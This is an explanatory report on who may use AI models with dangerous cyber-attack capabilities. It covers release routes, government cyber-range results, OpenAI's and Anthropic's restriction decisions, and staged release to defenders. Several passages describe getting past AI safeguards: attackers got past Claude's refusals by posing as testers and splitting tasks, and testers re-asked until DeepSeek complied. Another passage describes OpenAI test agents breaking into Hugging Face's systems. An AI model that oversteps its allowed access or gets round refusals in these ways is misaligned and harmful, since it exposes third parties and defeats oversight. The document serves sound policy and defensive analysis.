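# Who may use AI models with dangerous security capabilities, and what shapes the decision

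## AI security capabilities and the ways a model is opened to users

Large language models are trained on very large amounts of text and computer code, and answer written requests with more text or code. A model that can also run commands on a computer, read the results and choose its next step is called an agent. By 2026 the strongest models could find unknown flaws in software, write programs to exploit them, and carry an attack through a simulated company network without human help. Defenders want these abilities as much as criminals do, so developers such as the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI have had to choose who may use them, in what form and on what conditions.

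An access decision is a choice about who may use a model. Security capability means a model's ability to find software flaws, write exploits or carry out steps of a network attack.

### One flaw, from discovery to repair

Suppose a small company sells appointment software to dental practices. A patient who logs in can open her invoice at a web address ending in 1041. If she changes the number to 1042, she gets somebody else's invoice, because the software checks that she has logged in but not that the invoice is hers. The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw that lets a person do something the system should prevent.

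An exploit is a working method of taking advantage of a vulnerability. Here, ten lines of code would be enough to count upwards from 1, request each invoice and save whatever comes back. Flaws in a web browser or an operating system are usually much harder to exploit, and a specialist may spend weeks on one and fail. A model can be good at finding flaws but poor at exploiting them.

Until the company learns about the missing check, the flaw is a zero-day, because the company has had no days to fix it. One of the dental practices pays a security firm for a penetration test, an attack that a system's owner agrees to, within set limits, to learn where the system is weak. The tester notices the numbers in the address, writes the ten lines to prove that the whole file is open, and tells the company. The company corrects the program by adding the check and sends the correction, called a patch,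 to its customers.

The risk continues after a patch is released. An organisation that has not installed it is still exposed, and anyone who compares the old program with the new one can see which line changed and work back to the flaw. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security, advised organisations in December 2026 to patch within hours rather than days, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026).

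### Dual use

Suppose someone gives a model the code of the invoice page, asks whether one patient could read another's records, and requests a script that proves it. The request might come from the company's own programmer, the penetration tester, or a thief who has obtained the code and means to sell the records. All three would write much the same words, and the same answer would satisfy them all. They differ in whether they have permission and in what they do with the script afterwards, but the request contains neither fact. A claim of permission would not distinguish them, because the thief could make it too.

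Work that helps defenders and attackers in the same way is called dual use. Developers acknowledge this problem. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), for example, describes models becoming more capable in ways that can strengthen defences and also enable attacks of unprecedented speed and scale. A request for a patch leans towards defence, and a request for help staying hidden in a company's network leans towards attack, although a penetration tester may have a legitimate reason to make it. Most security work falls between the two.

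The same goes for the software that people build around models. Defenders run autonomous penetration-testing tools against their own systems, and some of these tools, such as Artex and Cairn, are free to download. According to the NCSC, as reported in UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*, attackers have used tools of this type in several incidents since September 2026 to break into organisations' systems and disrupt their work. The attackers looked for systems reachable from the internet and tried lists of weak passwords, without using any new vulnerabilities. People could always do this, but more slowly.

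### The routes to a model

A trained model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run the model. Most differences between the ways of opening a model to users depend on who holds the weights.

With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. Otherwise, the weights stay on machines that the developer or a partner controls, and users send requests there through a consumer product, such as the ChatGPT app, or through a programming interface (an API), which connects a customer's own software to the model. Large computing companies called cloud resellers may also host the model and sell access under their own contracts. Internal use by the developer's staff and the agents they run usually begins well before any customer uses the model.

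| Route | What the developer can see | What it can block | What it can take back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | Nothing, once a copy runs on a private machine | Nothing, apart from refusals trained into the model, which users can often remove | Nothing |
| Programming interface | Requests and answers, unless the contract rules out keeping them; often not the customer's own users | Single requests and whole accounts | An account's access, or the model |
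| Consumer product | Conversations and account details | Single requests, features and accounts | An account's access, though a banned user may return under another name |
| Cloud reseller | Whatever its agreement with the cloud company provides for | Requests, where its safeguards run alongside the model; accounts, usually with the cloud company's help | The model, within the terms of the agreement |
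| Internal use | Everything it chooses to record | Anything, under its own rules | Everything, at once |

Some business customers of a programming interface have zero data retention, meaning the developer keeps no record of their requests or the model's answers. Automatic checks can still screen each request as it arrives, but the developer cannot later search the account's history for suspicious patterns. This makes network attacks harder to detect, because they tend to consist of many steps that look ordinary individually.

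A developer also can't always tell from an account who is using its model. The NCSC found attackers pairing penetration-testing software with cheap open models or with illegal resellers of API access, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*. When an attacker goes through a reseller, the developer sees only the reseller's account.

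Publishing a model's weights, unlike the other routes, is irreversible. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests advanced models, explains that the developer can no longer detect and stop misuse, improve the safeguards when someone finds a way round them, control who uses the model, or withdraw it. AISI also notes that an organisation can run an open-weight model privately, without sending data to the developer, and can depend on it because the developer cannot change or retire it. A hospital checking its own code might value both. In July 2026 AISI put the best open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed ones in security work, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

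### Refusal training and classifiers

In refusal training, a developer gives a model many examples of harmful requests and adjusts its weights until it tends to decline them. An open-weight model keeps this tendency after release because it is stored in the weights, but the advantage is small because users who have the weights can remove it with further training. AISI describes techniques like refusal training as often easy to reverse. Its testers did not need to retrain DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. The model occasionally refused their tasks, mainly in reverse engineering (working out how a finished program functions without its source code), but they got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

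A classifier is a separate system that blocks requests or answers it rates as dangerous. One classifier may check the request before it reaches the model, and another may check the answer before it reaches the user. Either can wrongly block the dental company's programmer, who only wants to repair her invoice page, or let through a thief who has split his request into harmless-looking pieces. A stricter setting lets through fewer dangerous requests but blocks more legitimate ones. No setting eliminates both mistakes in dual-use work, because the programmer and the thief may send identical text, and a classifier that reads only the text has to treat them alike. To treat them differently, the developer needs to know something about the person sending the request.

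Because classifiers are separate from the model, a developer can run one set of weights for everybody, with a strict classifier for the public and a looser one, or none, for people it has checked. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are one model with two sets of safeguards. According to UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*, OpenAI says that the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra, its strongest model of late 2026, has stricter limits than the version AISI tested and that its security functions require separate verification. A model's test results therefore don't show what an ordinary subscriber can get from it unless the testers left the public safeguards on.

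### What government testers measured in 2026

AISI's earlier tests were mostly puzzles in which a model breaks into one system to find a hidden piece of text. Before April 2025, no model could solve any of the expert-level puzzles. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview solved 73% of them. Anthropic had opened that model only to selected organisations, through its Project Glasswing. A real attack needs many such steps in the right order, so AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack.

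The best known of these is The Last Ones, a corporate network of about 20 machines. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the agent starts with no passwords or other credentials and has to find vulnerabilities, steal credentials and move from machine to machine. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 runs, and it completed 22 steps on average. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16.

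A month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the first range in 6 of 10 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The newer Mythos Preview also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, where every earlier model had failed. These figures depend on how much computing the testers pay for. AISI's paper on the two ranges, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, found that performance rose steadily each time the testers multiplied the computing budget, with no point at which the gains stopped.

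Both ranges were easy targets in that they had no active defenders or defensive software, and a model faced no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm in a real company. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it initial access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the American security firm SpecterOps. It simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, with a network in three separately administered parts, encrypted or signed internal traffic and automatic protection on the machines. Unlike the earlier ranges, it has no way in planted by its builders. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both Astra models solved it in every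 completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) puts the count at 12 runs out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. The five hours in that headline refer to the fastest run, which cost about $50. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

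Help Net Security lists several reasons why this result may not carry over to a real company. Nobody was watching the network to notice the intruder and cut it off. The testers had turned off one of Windows' own protections for technical reasons. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users, and few organisations work like that now. A mistake in the set-up also let the models reach internal systems from the start, though without login credentials. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI as calling this "a position of assumed compromise". The Last Ones also begins after the first break-in, so neither range is good evidence about whether models can break in from outside.

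However, AISI regards the results as a minimum and suspects that the models can do more than it observed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, the NCSC's Peter Haigh noted that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one. He warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team, but he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

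Results on real products are more mixed. The testing firm Irregular tests models on real software and hardware with no planted flaws, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model found and exploited several zero-days, some of them in widely used software. The model failed most of the medium and hard challenges and all of those in the top category.

### Existence, release and permission

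News reports about these models often confuse whether a capability exists with whether the developer has released it and who may use it. GPT-6.2 Astra shows the difference. Constantin reports that AISI tested a pre-release version with its security safeguards off from 10 to 13 November 2026. The capability therefore already existed, and a few government testers had full access to it, but the public could not yet use the model at all. When OpenAI launched the model about a week later, subscribers could use it, but the security functions still required separate verification.

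A model's capabilities can also change while access to it stays the same. The version of Mythos Preview that doubled the earlier score on The Last Ones had no new product name or public launch, and Anthropic gave it to its existing partners, according to The Decoder.

A developer that offers a model through an interface can keep changing who may use it, account by account, after release. Once the developer publishes the weights, anyone can use the model, and the developer cannot withdraw that access.

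## Deciding when a capability is dangerous enough to restrict

To restrict models consistently, a developer needs a rule for when a model is too capable to offer to everyone. In 2026, OpenAI limited GPT-6 Astra under a written rule of this kind, while Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview without one.

### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which a developer's own rules require stronger safeguards or narrower access. Anthropic describes this as an "if-then" commitment, meaning that if a model exceeds a certain level, the company takes certain precautions. The company writes the condition before any model meets it, when it has less reason to adjust the wording to suit a product that is ready to launch.

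Laboratories have to infer from substitute tasks whether a model has reached a threshold, because nobody can safely measure whether it could break into a real power company. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), certain scores on automated tests indicate that a model may have reached a threshold. An internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, then considers the scores alongside other evidence, such as trials by human experts, and judges whether it has. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on the model's capability, because users may later find ways to get more out of it.

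A threshold describes what a model can do. It doesn't predict harm, which also depends on how many attackers get access to the model, what they want and how well their targets defend themselves. Developers can still sell a model that crosses a threshold if they judge that its safeguards reduce the risk enough.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's framework covers only severe harm, which means thousands of people killed or badly injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It has two levels for cyber security.

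A model reaches High if it removes the bottlenecks that keep attackers from working on a larger scale. It could do this by "automating end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets", or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities useful in real attacks. A hardened target is a system deliberately made difficult to attack. Before OpenAI offers a High model to customers, it must have strong safeguards against misuse and have tightened the security around the model itself. Large-scale use by its own staff requires safeguards against harmful actions that the model takes without being asked.

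A model reaches Critical if, without human help, it can find zero-days in many hardened systems that people depend on and write working exploits for them "of all severity levels", or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from a general instruction. Critical therefore covers an unprecedented threat, whereas High covers an increase in familiar kinds of attack. At Critical, OpenAI must have safeguards during development as well as before release, and its rule is to "halt further development" until it has specified which safeguards would be adequate.

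### How OpenAI applied the levels to Astra

In February 2026, OpenAI took the precaution of treating its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as High capability. It had already announced that it would plan as though each new model could reach that level.

Astra raised the same problem at the next level up, Critical. Based on a few days of internal tests and expert opinion, OpenAI announced on 7 August that it "cannot rule out" Critical capability. It restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, began monitoring all agents running on the model, and paused internal work that did not yet meet the stricter controls. Its rule would have required a full halt if OpenAI had found Astra to be Critical before specifying adequate safeguards, but it had not made that finding.

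Some of the delay came from a separate incident in July, when OpenAI agents taking a security test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks to strengthen its controls. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, cites both the break-in and the preliminary evidence about Astra.

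On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI designated Astra its first Critical model. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known vulnerabilities, but the score alone was not enough evidence because the company worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 newer flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did far better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. Human experts then directed Astra to attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. For the browser, it built an attack that ran commands on the computer when someone opened a web page file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control.

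These published results are narrower than the definition, which requires exploits in many hardened critical systems. OpenAI describes results for only one browser and one operating system, both unnamed. Astra also failed most of the medium and hard challenges in Irregular's outside tests, which raises doubt about whether it meets the definition. OpenAI may have unpublished results, but the public evidence suggests that its designation involved a good deal of judgement.

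OpenAI began a broad release of Astra on 3 September despite the designation, having concluded that its safeguards reduced the risk enough. It initially limited advanced security work to a small group of testers and planned to give more defenders access later.

### Anthropic's decision on Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the report on the model's tests, explains why the company limited access to selected organisations. The model had found and exploited zero-days in major operating systems and web browsers on its own, and the same ability could speed up attacks if the model were widely available.

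Anthropic did not base this decision on a formal cyber threshold. It has a counterpart to OpenAI's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, but according to a footnote in the system card, the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Under that policy, Anthropic assessed whether the model could help with chemical and biological weapons, take harmful actions of its own or automate research. It reported the security tests separately. An earlier version of the policy had listed cyber operations as a capability that would "require significant investigation", according to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*.

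Acting outside the policy let Anthropic respond to a danger for which it had not written a rule, but outsiders had no threshold set in advance to check the decision against. OpenAI's written definition gives them something to check against, although the company still uses its own judgement to decide whether the evidence meets the definition.

Anthropic restricted who could use Mythos Preview more than what they could do with it. Its classifiers monitored for misuse but did not block the partners' requests. For later models on general release, the company planned to block work with almost no innocent purpose, such as writing computer worms, and to block exploit development in most cases. It put searching for vulnerabilities in a milder category because many people do it for good reasons.

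### The case for restriction

The argument for restricting a model like this has four premises:

1. The model can find or exploit flaws that matter.
2. Attackers could not do the same without it.
3. Attackers would use it if they could.
4. Restricting the model would stop them.

If any of these is false, restriction hinders defenders without protecting anyone. Anthropic's critics focused on what the model could do and whether cheaper models could do the same.

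### What Mythos Preview could do

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presents Anthropic's technical case. It reports thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including one that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Most of this was impossible to check at the time, because over 99% of the flaws had no patch yet and publishing them would have helped attackers. But Anthropic hired outside specialists to review 198 of the reports, and their severity ratings exactly matched the model's in 89% of cases.

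The most disputed figure comes from a test on the Firefox 147 browser. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 50 groups of crashes that an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, had already found, and asked it to turn them into working exploits. Mythos Preview made five attempts from each group and succeeded in 181 of the 250, or 72.4%. Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts.

The model attacked Firefox's JavaScript engine in a test program rather than a complete browser, without the sandbox that normally separates a web page from the rest of the computer. Nearly all of its successes used the same two bugs, whichever group of crashes it started from. When Anthropic removed those bugs, the success rate fell below 5%.

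Critics took this as a sign that the headline figure was inflated. The 72.4% is certainly not the share of Firefox bugs that the model could exploit, but choosing the best bug was part of the task, and a real attacker needs only one that works. It matters little that the two bugs were already patched, since every bug in the test was. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview stayed ahead of a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, once the two bugs were removed. Some accounts say Sonnet overtook it, but Anthropic says Sonnet only improved on its own earlier result.

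Independent evidence on Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities is mixed, and *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay by a penetration tester, reviews much of it. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview took full control with 16 to 18 of 41 bugs, compared with one or two for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but the two models were about equal at most other security tasks. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used download tool cURL, got only one minor vulnerability from a Mythos Preview scan and called the model's launch a marketing stunt. However, cURL is small and has had many audits.

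Firefox benefited much more from the model. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* reports that Firefox 150 fixed all 271 vulnerabilities, but that the official notice credited only three entries to Claude, so many of the flaws were probably minor. In Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), the developers recall that a few months earlier they knew AI bug reports mostly as "unwanted slop".

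The evidence supports the claim that Mythos Preview was a large advance in writing exploits for difficult software, but not that it was far ahead at every kind of attack.

### What attackers could do without it

AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding and repairing vulnerabilities, argued that cheap models could already do much of this work. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, the company's founder, Fort, reports that all eight of the small or inexpensive models he tested identified one of Anthropic's main examples, a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. One of those models cost 11 cents per million tokens (the word fragments developers use to calculate charges).

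The models had an easier task than Mythos Preview. Fort showed them only the function that contained the flaw, explained how it handled data from the network, and asked for an assessment. Mythos Preview had worked through the source code with little more instruction than a request to find a vulnerability. Fort acknowledged the difference and wrote that his tests did not show that open models could find and exploit the flaw unaided.

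A reader then tried one of the small models on the corrected code, and it reported a vulnerability there too. Fort repeated the test three times on both the original and the corrected code. Of the six models whose results he lists, only one was right every time. Three called the corrected code vulnerable in every run, so their success on the original is weak evidence that they understood the flaw. The OpenBSD bug was also much harder for the small models. Only one of the eight explained it fully, even though the question hinted at where to look.

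Attempts to repeat the work under more realistic conditions have had conflicting results. According to the penetration tester's essay, the security company Semgrep gave models such as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 the right files and asked them to find vulnerabilities, and none found either flaw. AISLE's *System Over Model* later reported that small models had found the FreeBSD flaw without hand-picked extracts when the company's own software guided them through the code. Both results are compatible with the conclusion that the surrounding software matters more than the model, though AISLE has a commercial interest in that conclusion. Neither company's work shows that a cheap model can write the exploit. Even when shown the flaw, none of Fort's models proposed the method Mythos Preview had used, delivering an oversized attack in 15 pieces.

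These comparisons matter because of marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what attackers can already do. Astra adds almost no risk when a thief uses it to read other patients' invoices at the dental practice, since he could have changed the number in the web address himself. It adds a great deal of risk if it writes him a working attack on a hardened browser, which he could never have written.

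A model can be dangerous even if it only does what human experts can already do, because it can make that work cheaper and available to more people. Mozilla says that an elite human researcher could have found all 271 of the Firefox flaws, but few attackers can hire one. Anthropic's search of OpenBSD took a thousand runs, cost under $20,000 and turned up several dozen other findings. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning. OpenAI's framework accounts for this by counting a harm as new if existing tools could not cause it on the same scale, at the same cost or in the hands of the same users.

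The result also depends on the baseline. For that test of newness, OpenAI compares a model with the tools available around 2021, so the threshold does not move as models improve. When OpenAI judges safeguards, it also considers the risk from other companies' models, and under certain conditions it may relax its own safeguards in response. Comparing a model only with its latest rival can miss a large cumulative increase, because each release may add only a little to the one before.

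### Whether attackers would use it

In November 2025 Anthropic reported what it called the first AI-orchestrated espionage campaign, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group it labelled GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to attack about 30 organisations and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. The attackers got past the model's refusals by claiming to be a security firm carrying out authorised tests and by dividing the attack into tasks that looked harmless on their own.

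The account is Anthropic's own, but it is good evidence that capable attackers will use a commercial model when they can. In autumn 2026, Britain's NCSC reported attacks that combined free testing tools with cheap models. These attacks suggest that less sophisticated groups will do the same.

The campaign is weaker evidence about marginal risk. A state-sponsored group already has skilled people and could have attacked the same organisations without Claude, though more slowly. The group also used an ordinary public model, months before Mythos Preview existed, so the campaign does not show how much more damage the newer model would have done.

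### Whether restriction would stop them

Restricting one model stops attackers only if they cannot get around the restriction or use another model. Safeguards on a public model reduce misuse but do not end it. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests that used tricks to get forbidden help with attacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers and account monitoring may catch some of the rest, but a persistent attacker can try many times.

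Withholding a model gives outsiders fewer chances to misuse it, but it doesn't affect other developers' models. When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, the model's large lead was in exploit writing, so that was the ability Anthropic could keep from attackers. But within five months Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, and only OpenAI's restrictions kept the public from using that ability in full. Because open-weight models are only months behind, restriction can delay attackers but is unlikely to stop them for good.

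Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit most from models with dangerous security capabilities in the long run, as they did from earlier automatic bug-finding tools. But they think attackers could gain the advantage first if laboratories release the models carelessly.

### Acting on "cannot rule out"

A developer that restricts a model before confirming that it is dangerous risks restricting it unnecessarily. Let *p* be the chance that the model has the dangerous capability, *H* the harm that restriction would prevent if it does, and *L* the loss from restricting it. On average, restriction is worthwhile when *p* × *H* is greater than *L*. If the harm were 50 times the loss, a chance of just over 2% would be enough.

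Nobody has reliable figures for these quantities, but the formula shows where people disagree. *H* includes only the damage that the restriction would prevent, so it excludes what attackers could do without the model and what they would do despite the restriction. Someone who accepts AISLE's argument will put *H* much lower than Anthropic does, even if both agree about what the model can do.

Restricting too much harms legitimate users, including defenders whose systems stay vulnerable while they wait for access. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards could interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). A person using ChatGPT may be able to review the action and continue, but a task sent through the API stops.

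If the developer restricts too little, attackers may get exploits that the developer cannot take back, even if it withdraws the model the next day. It can lift an unnecessary restriction at any time. This is a good reason to restrict first while tests continue, as OpenAI did for the 25 days between its warning about Astra and its designation. It is a weaker reason to keep a restriction for long, because the harm to defenders grows every week.

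"Cannot rule out" is also becoming an easier condition to meet. Mythos Preview solved every challenge that Anthropic gave it from Cybench, a standard set of security puzzles, in every attempt. A perfect score cannot show that a model's abilities fall below a threshold. As models get perfect scores on more tests, developers will be unable to rule out dangerous capabilities in most of their new models, and the decision will depend on whether the safeguards work. This was already the case with Astra, which OpenAI concluded was Critical but released because it trusted the safeguards it had added.

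## Staged release and the head start for defenders

A developer can release a restricted model to some people before others. If the people who repair software get it first, they can find and fix flaws before criminals have anything as good. Anthropic followed this plan with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and has since published enough figures to check parts of the plan.

### Three ways to limit access

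Staged release means opening a model to successively larger groups over time. An early example is GPT-2, a text-writing model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI worried that people would use it to produce fake news and spam, so at first it published only a small version with 124 million parameters. In May it published a larger version and let a few research partners study the full model, which had 1.5 billion. In November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse, it published the full model for anyone to download. By then the delay had become much less useful, because two researchers from Brown University had trained and published their own copy in August.

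OpenAI controlled when people got GPT-2 but not how they used it, because each release consisted of downloadable weights. Under structured access, an idea the researcher Toby Shevlane set out in 2022, the developer keeps the weights and lets people reach the model only through a channel it controls, so that it can limit what they do and prevent them from altering the model. A model behind a programming interface is an example, even if the developer opens it to every customer on the first day.

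Differential access means shaping access so that defenders benefit from a capability more, or sooner, than attackers do. A developer can do this without restricting anyone, for example by selling a model to everyone but giving hospitals free use of it and engineers to help them.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing, the programme that gave organisations access to Mythos Preview, combined all of these. Anthropic kept the weights, began with about 50 organisations before adding more, and chose them because they defend software or services that many other people depend on. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, calls Glasswing a differential access programme in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026).

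### Matching access to the model and the defender

A year earlier, a 2025 report had worked out how developers might practise differential access. Its complaint was that they usually looked only at a capability's harmful uses, without asking whether important defenders could use it safely. Some organisations therefore went without tools that attackers might soon get elsewhere. The report proposed three approaches, which become stricter as the capability becomes more dangerous:

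- **Promote Access** suits low-risk capabilities. The developer opens the model widely, perhaps by publishing the weights, and encourages defenders to adopt it with money or technical help.
- **Manage Access** suits medium-risk capabilities. The developer checks who its customers are and controls which functions each of them can use.
- **Deny by Default** suits the highest-risk capabilities, such as those that would give many people the attacking power of a state. Only a few defenders get access, under constant monitoring. In the most extreme form, only the developer and governments do.

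A developer first assesses what the model can do and decides what it wants to achieve, such as fewer flaws in widely used free software. It then rates possible users on maturity, which is an organisation's ability to use the model securely, and criticality, which is how much damage the organisation's failure would do to others. More capable models generally require more mature users.

A large cloud company might score high on both scales, and a dental practice low on both. An organisation with high criticality and low maturity is a harder case. A regional water company, for example, might supply half a million people but employ only one person to look after its computers. It needs protection urgently, but it might not be able to keep a dangerous model safe or act on what the model finds.

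One of the report's four example schemes, High-Capability Adversarial Testing as a Service, would suit the water company. It applies Deny by Default. An operator, possibly a government, lets very few people use the model. Those people attack other organisations' systems with the owners' agreement, imitating a hostile state. The water company would learn how the attackers got in without using the model. But the operator could serve only as many clients as its staff could handle, and the water company would still have to do the repairs.

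Another of the report's schemes is closer to Glasswing. Developers would bring together a small, trusted group of "keystone defenders" to reduce software flaws and detect attacks better.

### What a head start has to achieve

The head start is the time between when defenders first use a capability and when attackers gain access to an equivalent one. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes Glasswing as giving defenders "a window of time to find and fix vulnerabilities".

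For a staged release to give defenders a useful head start, they must get the capability first, and attackers must have no equivalent in the meantime. Defenders must also find the same flaws attackers would find later. They must then repair those flaws, and users must install the repairs, before the head start ends.

Suppose attackers with a model like Mythos Preview would find 1,000 flaws, and defenders find all of them on the first day. If defenders fix a share *r* of the open flaws each month, 1,000 × (1 − *r*)ⁿ are still open after *n* months.

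If defenders start with 1,000 flaws and fix 10% of those remaining each month, 590 are still open after five months and 349 after ten. If they fix 30% each month, only 168 are open after five months. At 10%, reaching 168 would take about 17 months. Defenders therefore gain more from tripling the repair rate than from doubling the head start from five months to ten.

The calculation favors defenders because it assumes that they find every flaw. If they find only 800 of the 1,000 flaws, the other 200 stay open however fast defenders fix the rest. If they fix 30% of the remaining known flaws each month, 334 flaws would still be open after five months, about twice as many as if they had found all 1,000.

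The location of the remaining flaws also matters. If the 1,000 flaws are in 1,000 different products, each repair protects the users of one more product. If they are all in one browser, an attacker still has 168 to choose from after five months of fast repairs, and may need only one or two.

### How Glasswing grew

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the programme on 7 April with 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks before the announcement.

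On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. Every new partner had to meet security requirements before getting access.

That brought the total to about 200 organisations. In the same announcement, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers (the people who look after open-source software) would probably need the most advanced tools. The programme put a few important defenders first. Nearly everyone else relied on them to repair shared software, and got no help with flaws in their own software.

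In August Anthropic also let business customers scan their own code with Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, through a product called Claude Security. Customers get a list of flaws and suggested patches but cannot give the model other instructions, such as to write an exploit. In October Anthropic merged Glasswing into its wider programme for verified security professionals.

### What the partners found, and who counted

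The first update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, the two most serious ratings. Most partners had found hundreds each. The internet company Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and judged the model's false-alarm rate better than human testers'.

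Later figures are much larger. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* reports that partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their own systems between April and July. Anthropic found another 5,500 by scanning open-source software between April and October. More than 33,000 of the vulnerabilities had a high or critical rating.

The May total of 10,000 includes only serious flaws, while the July total of 129,000 includes flaws of every severity, so the difference between them doesn't measure growth. Comparing 10,000 with 33,000 is better but still rough because the later number also includes open-source findings.

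The figures from partners' systems are hard to check. They come from only a subset of partners, so the true total is probably higher. Help Net Security does not give the size of the subset or explain who verified the flaws and rated their severity, and the May update doesn't explain how partners rated the severity of the flaws in their systems.

Anthropic has published much more about its open-source scan, which is separate from the partners' work on their own systems. Claude first gives each finding a severity rating. One of six outside security firms may then reproduce the flaw and give its own rating, and the maintainer may later give another. By 22 May the firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had checked 1,752 findings that Claude rated high or critical. Of these, 1,587 were real vulnerabilities, but only 1,094, or 62% of those checked, were confirmed as high or critical.

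Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, found a similar gap in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). Among findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. Maintainers usually rate a flaw only when they publish a notice about it, so these findings may not be typical. Still, both comparisons suggest that Claude overrates roughly four in ten of the flaws it rates as serious. Agreement was much higher in Anthropic's April review, where 89% of the ratings matched exactly. If the partners relied on Claude's ratings, their share of the 33,000 is probably too high as well.

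There is little direct evidence on whether defenders find the same flaws that attackers would. Garrity counted 18 flaws among Anthropic's published findings that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them. This suggests that different people searching the same code find some of the same flaws, but it doesn't show how often.

### How many flaws have a patch

Garrity's best-known figure concerns repairs. Almost five months after Glasswing began, he found that 202 of 26,153 findings had a fix, or 0.8%.

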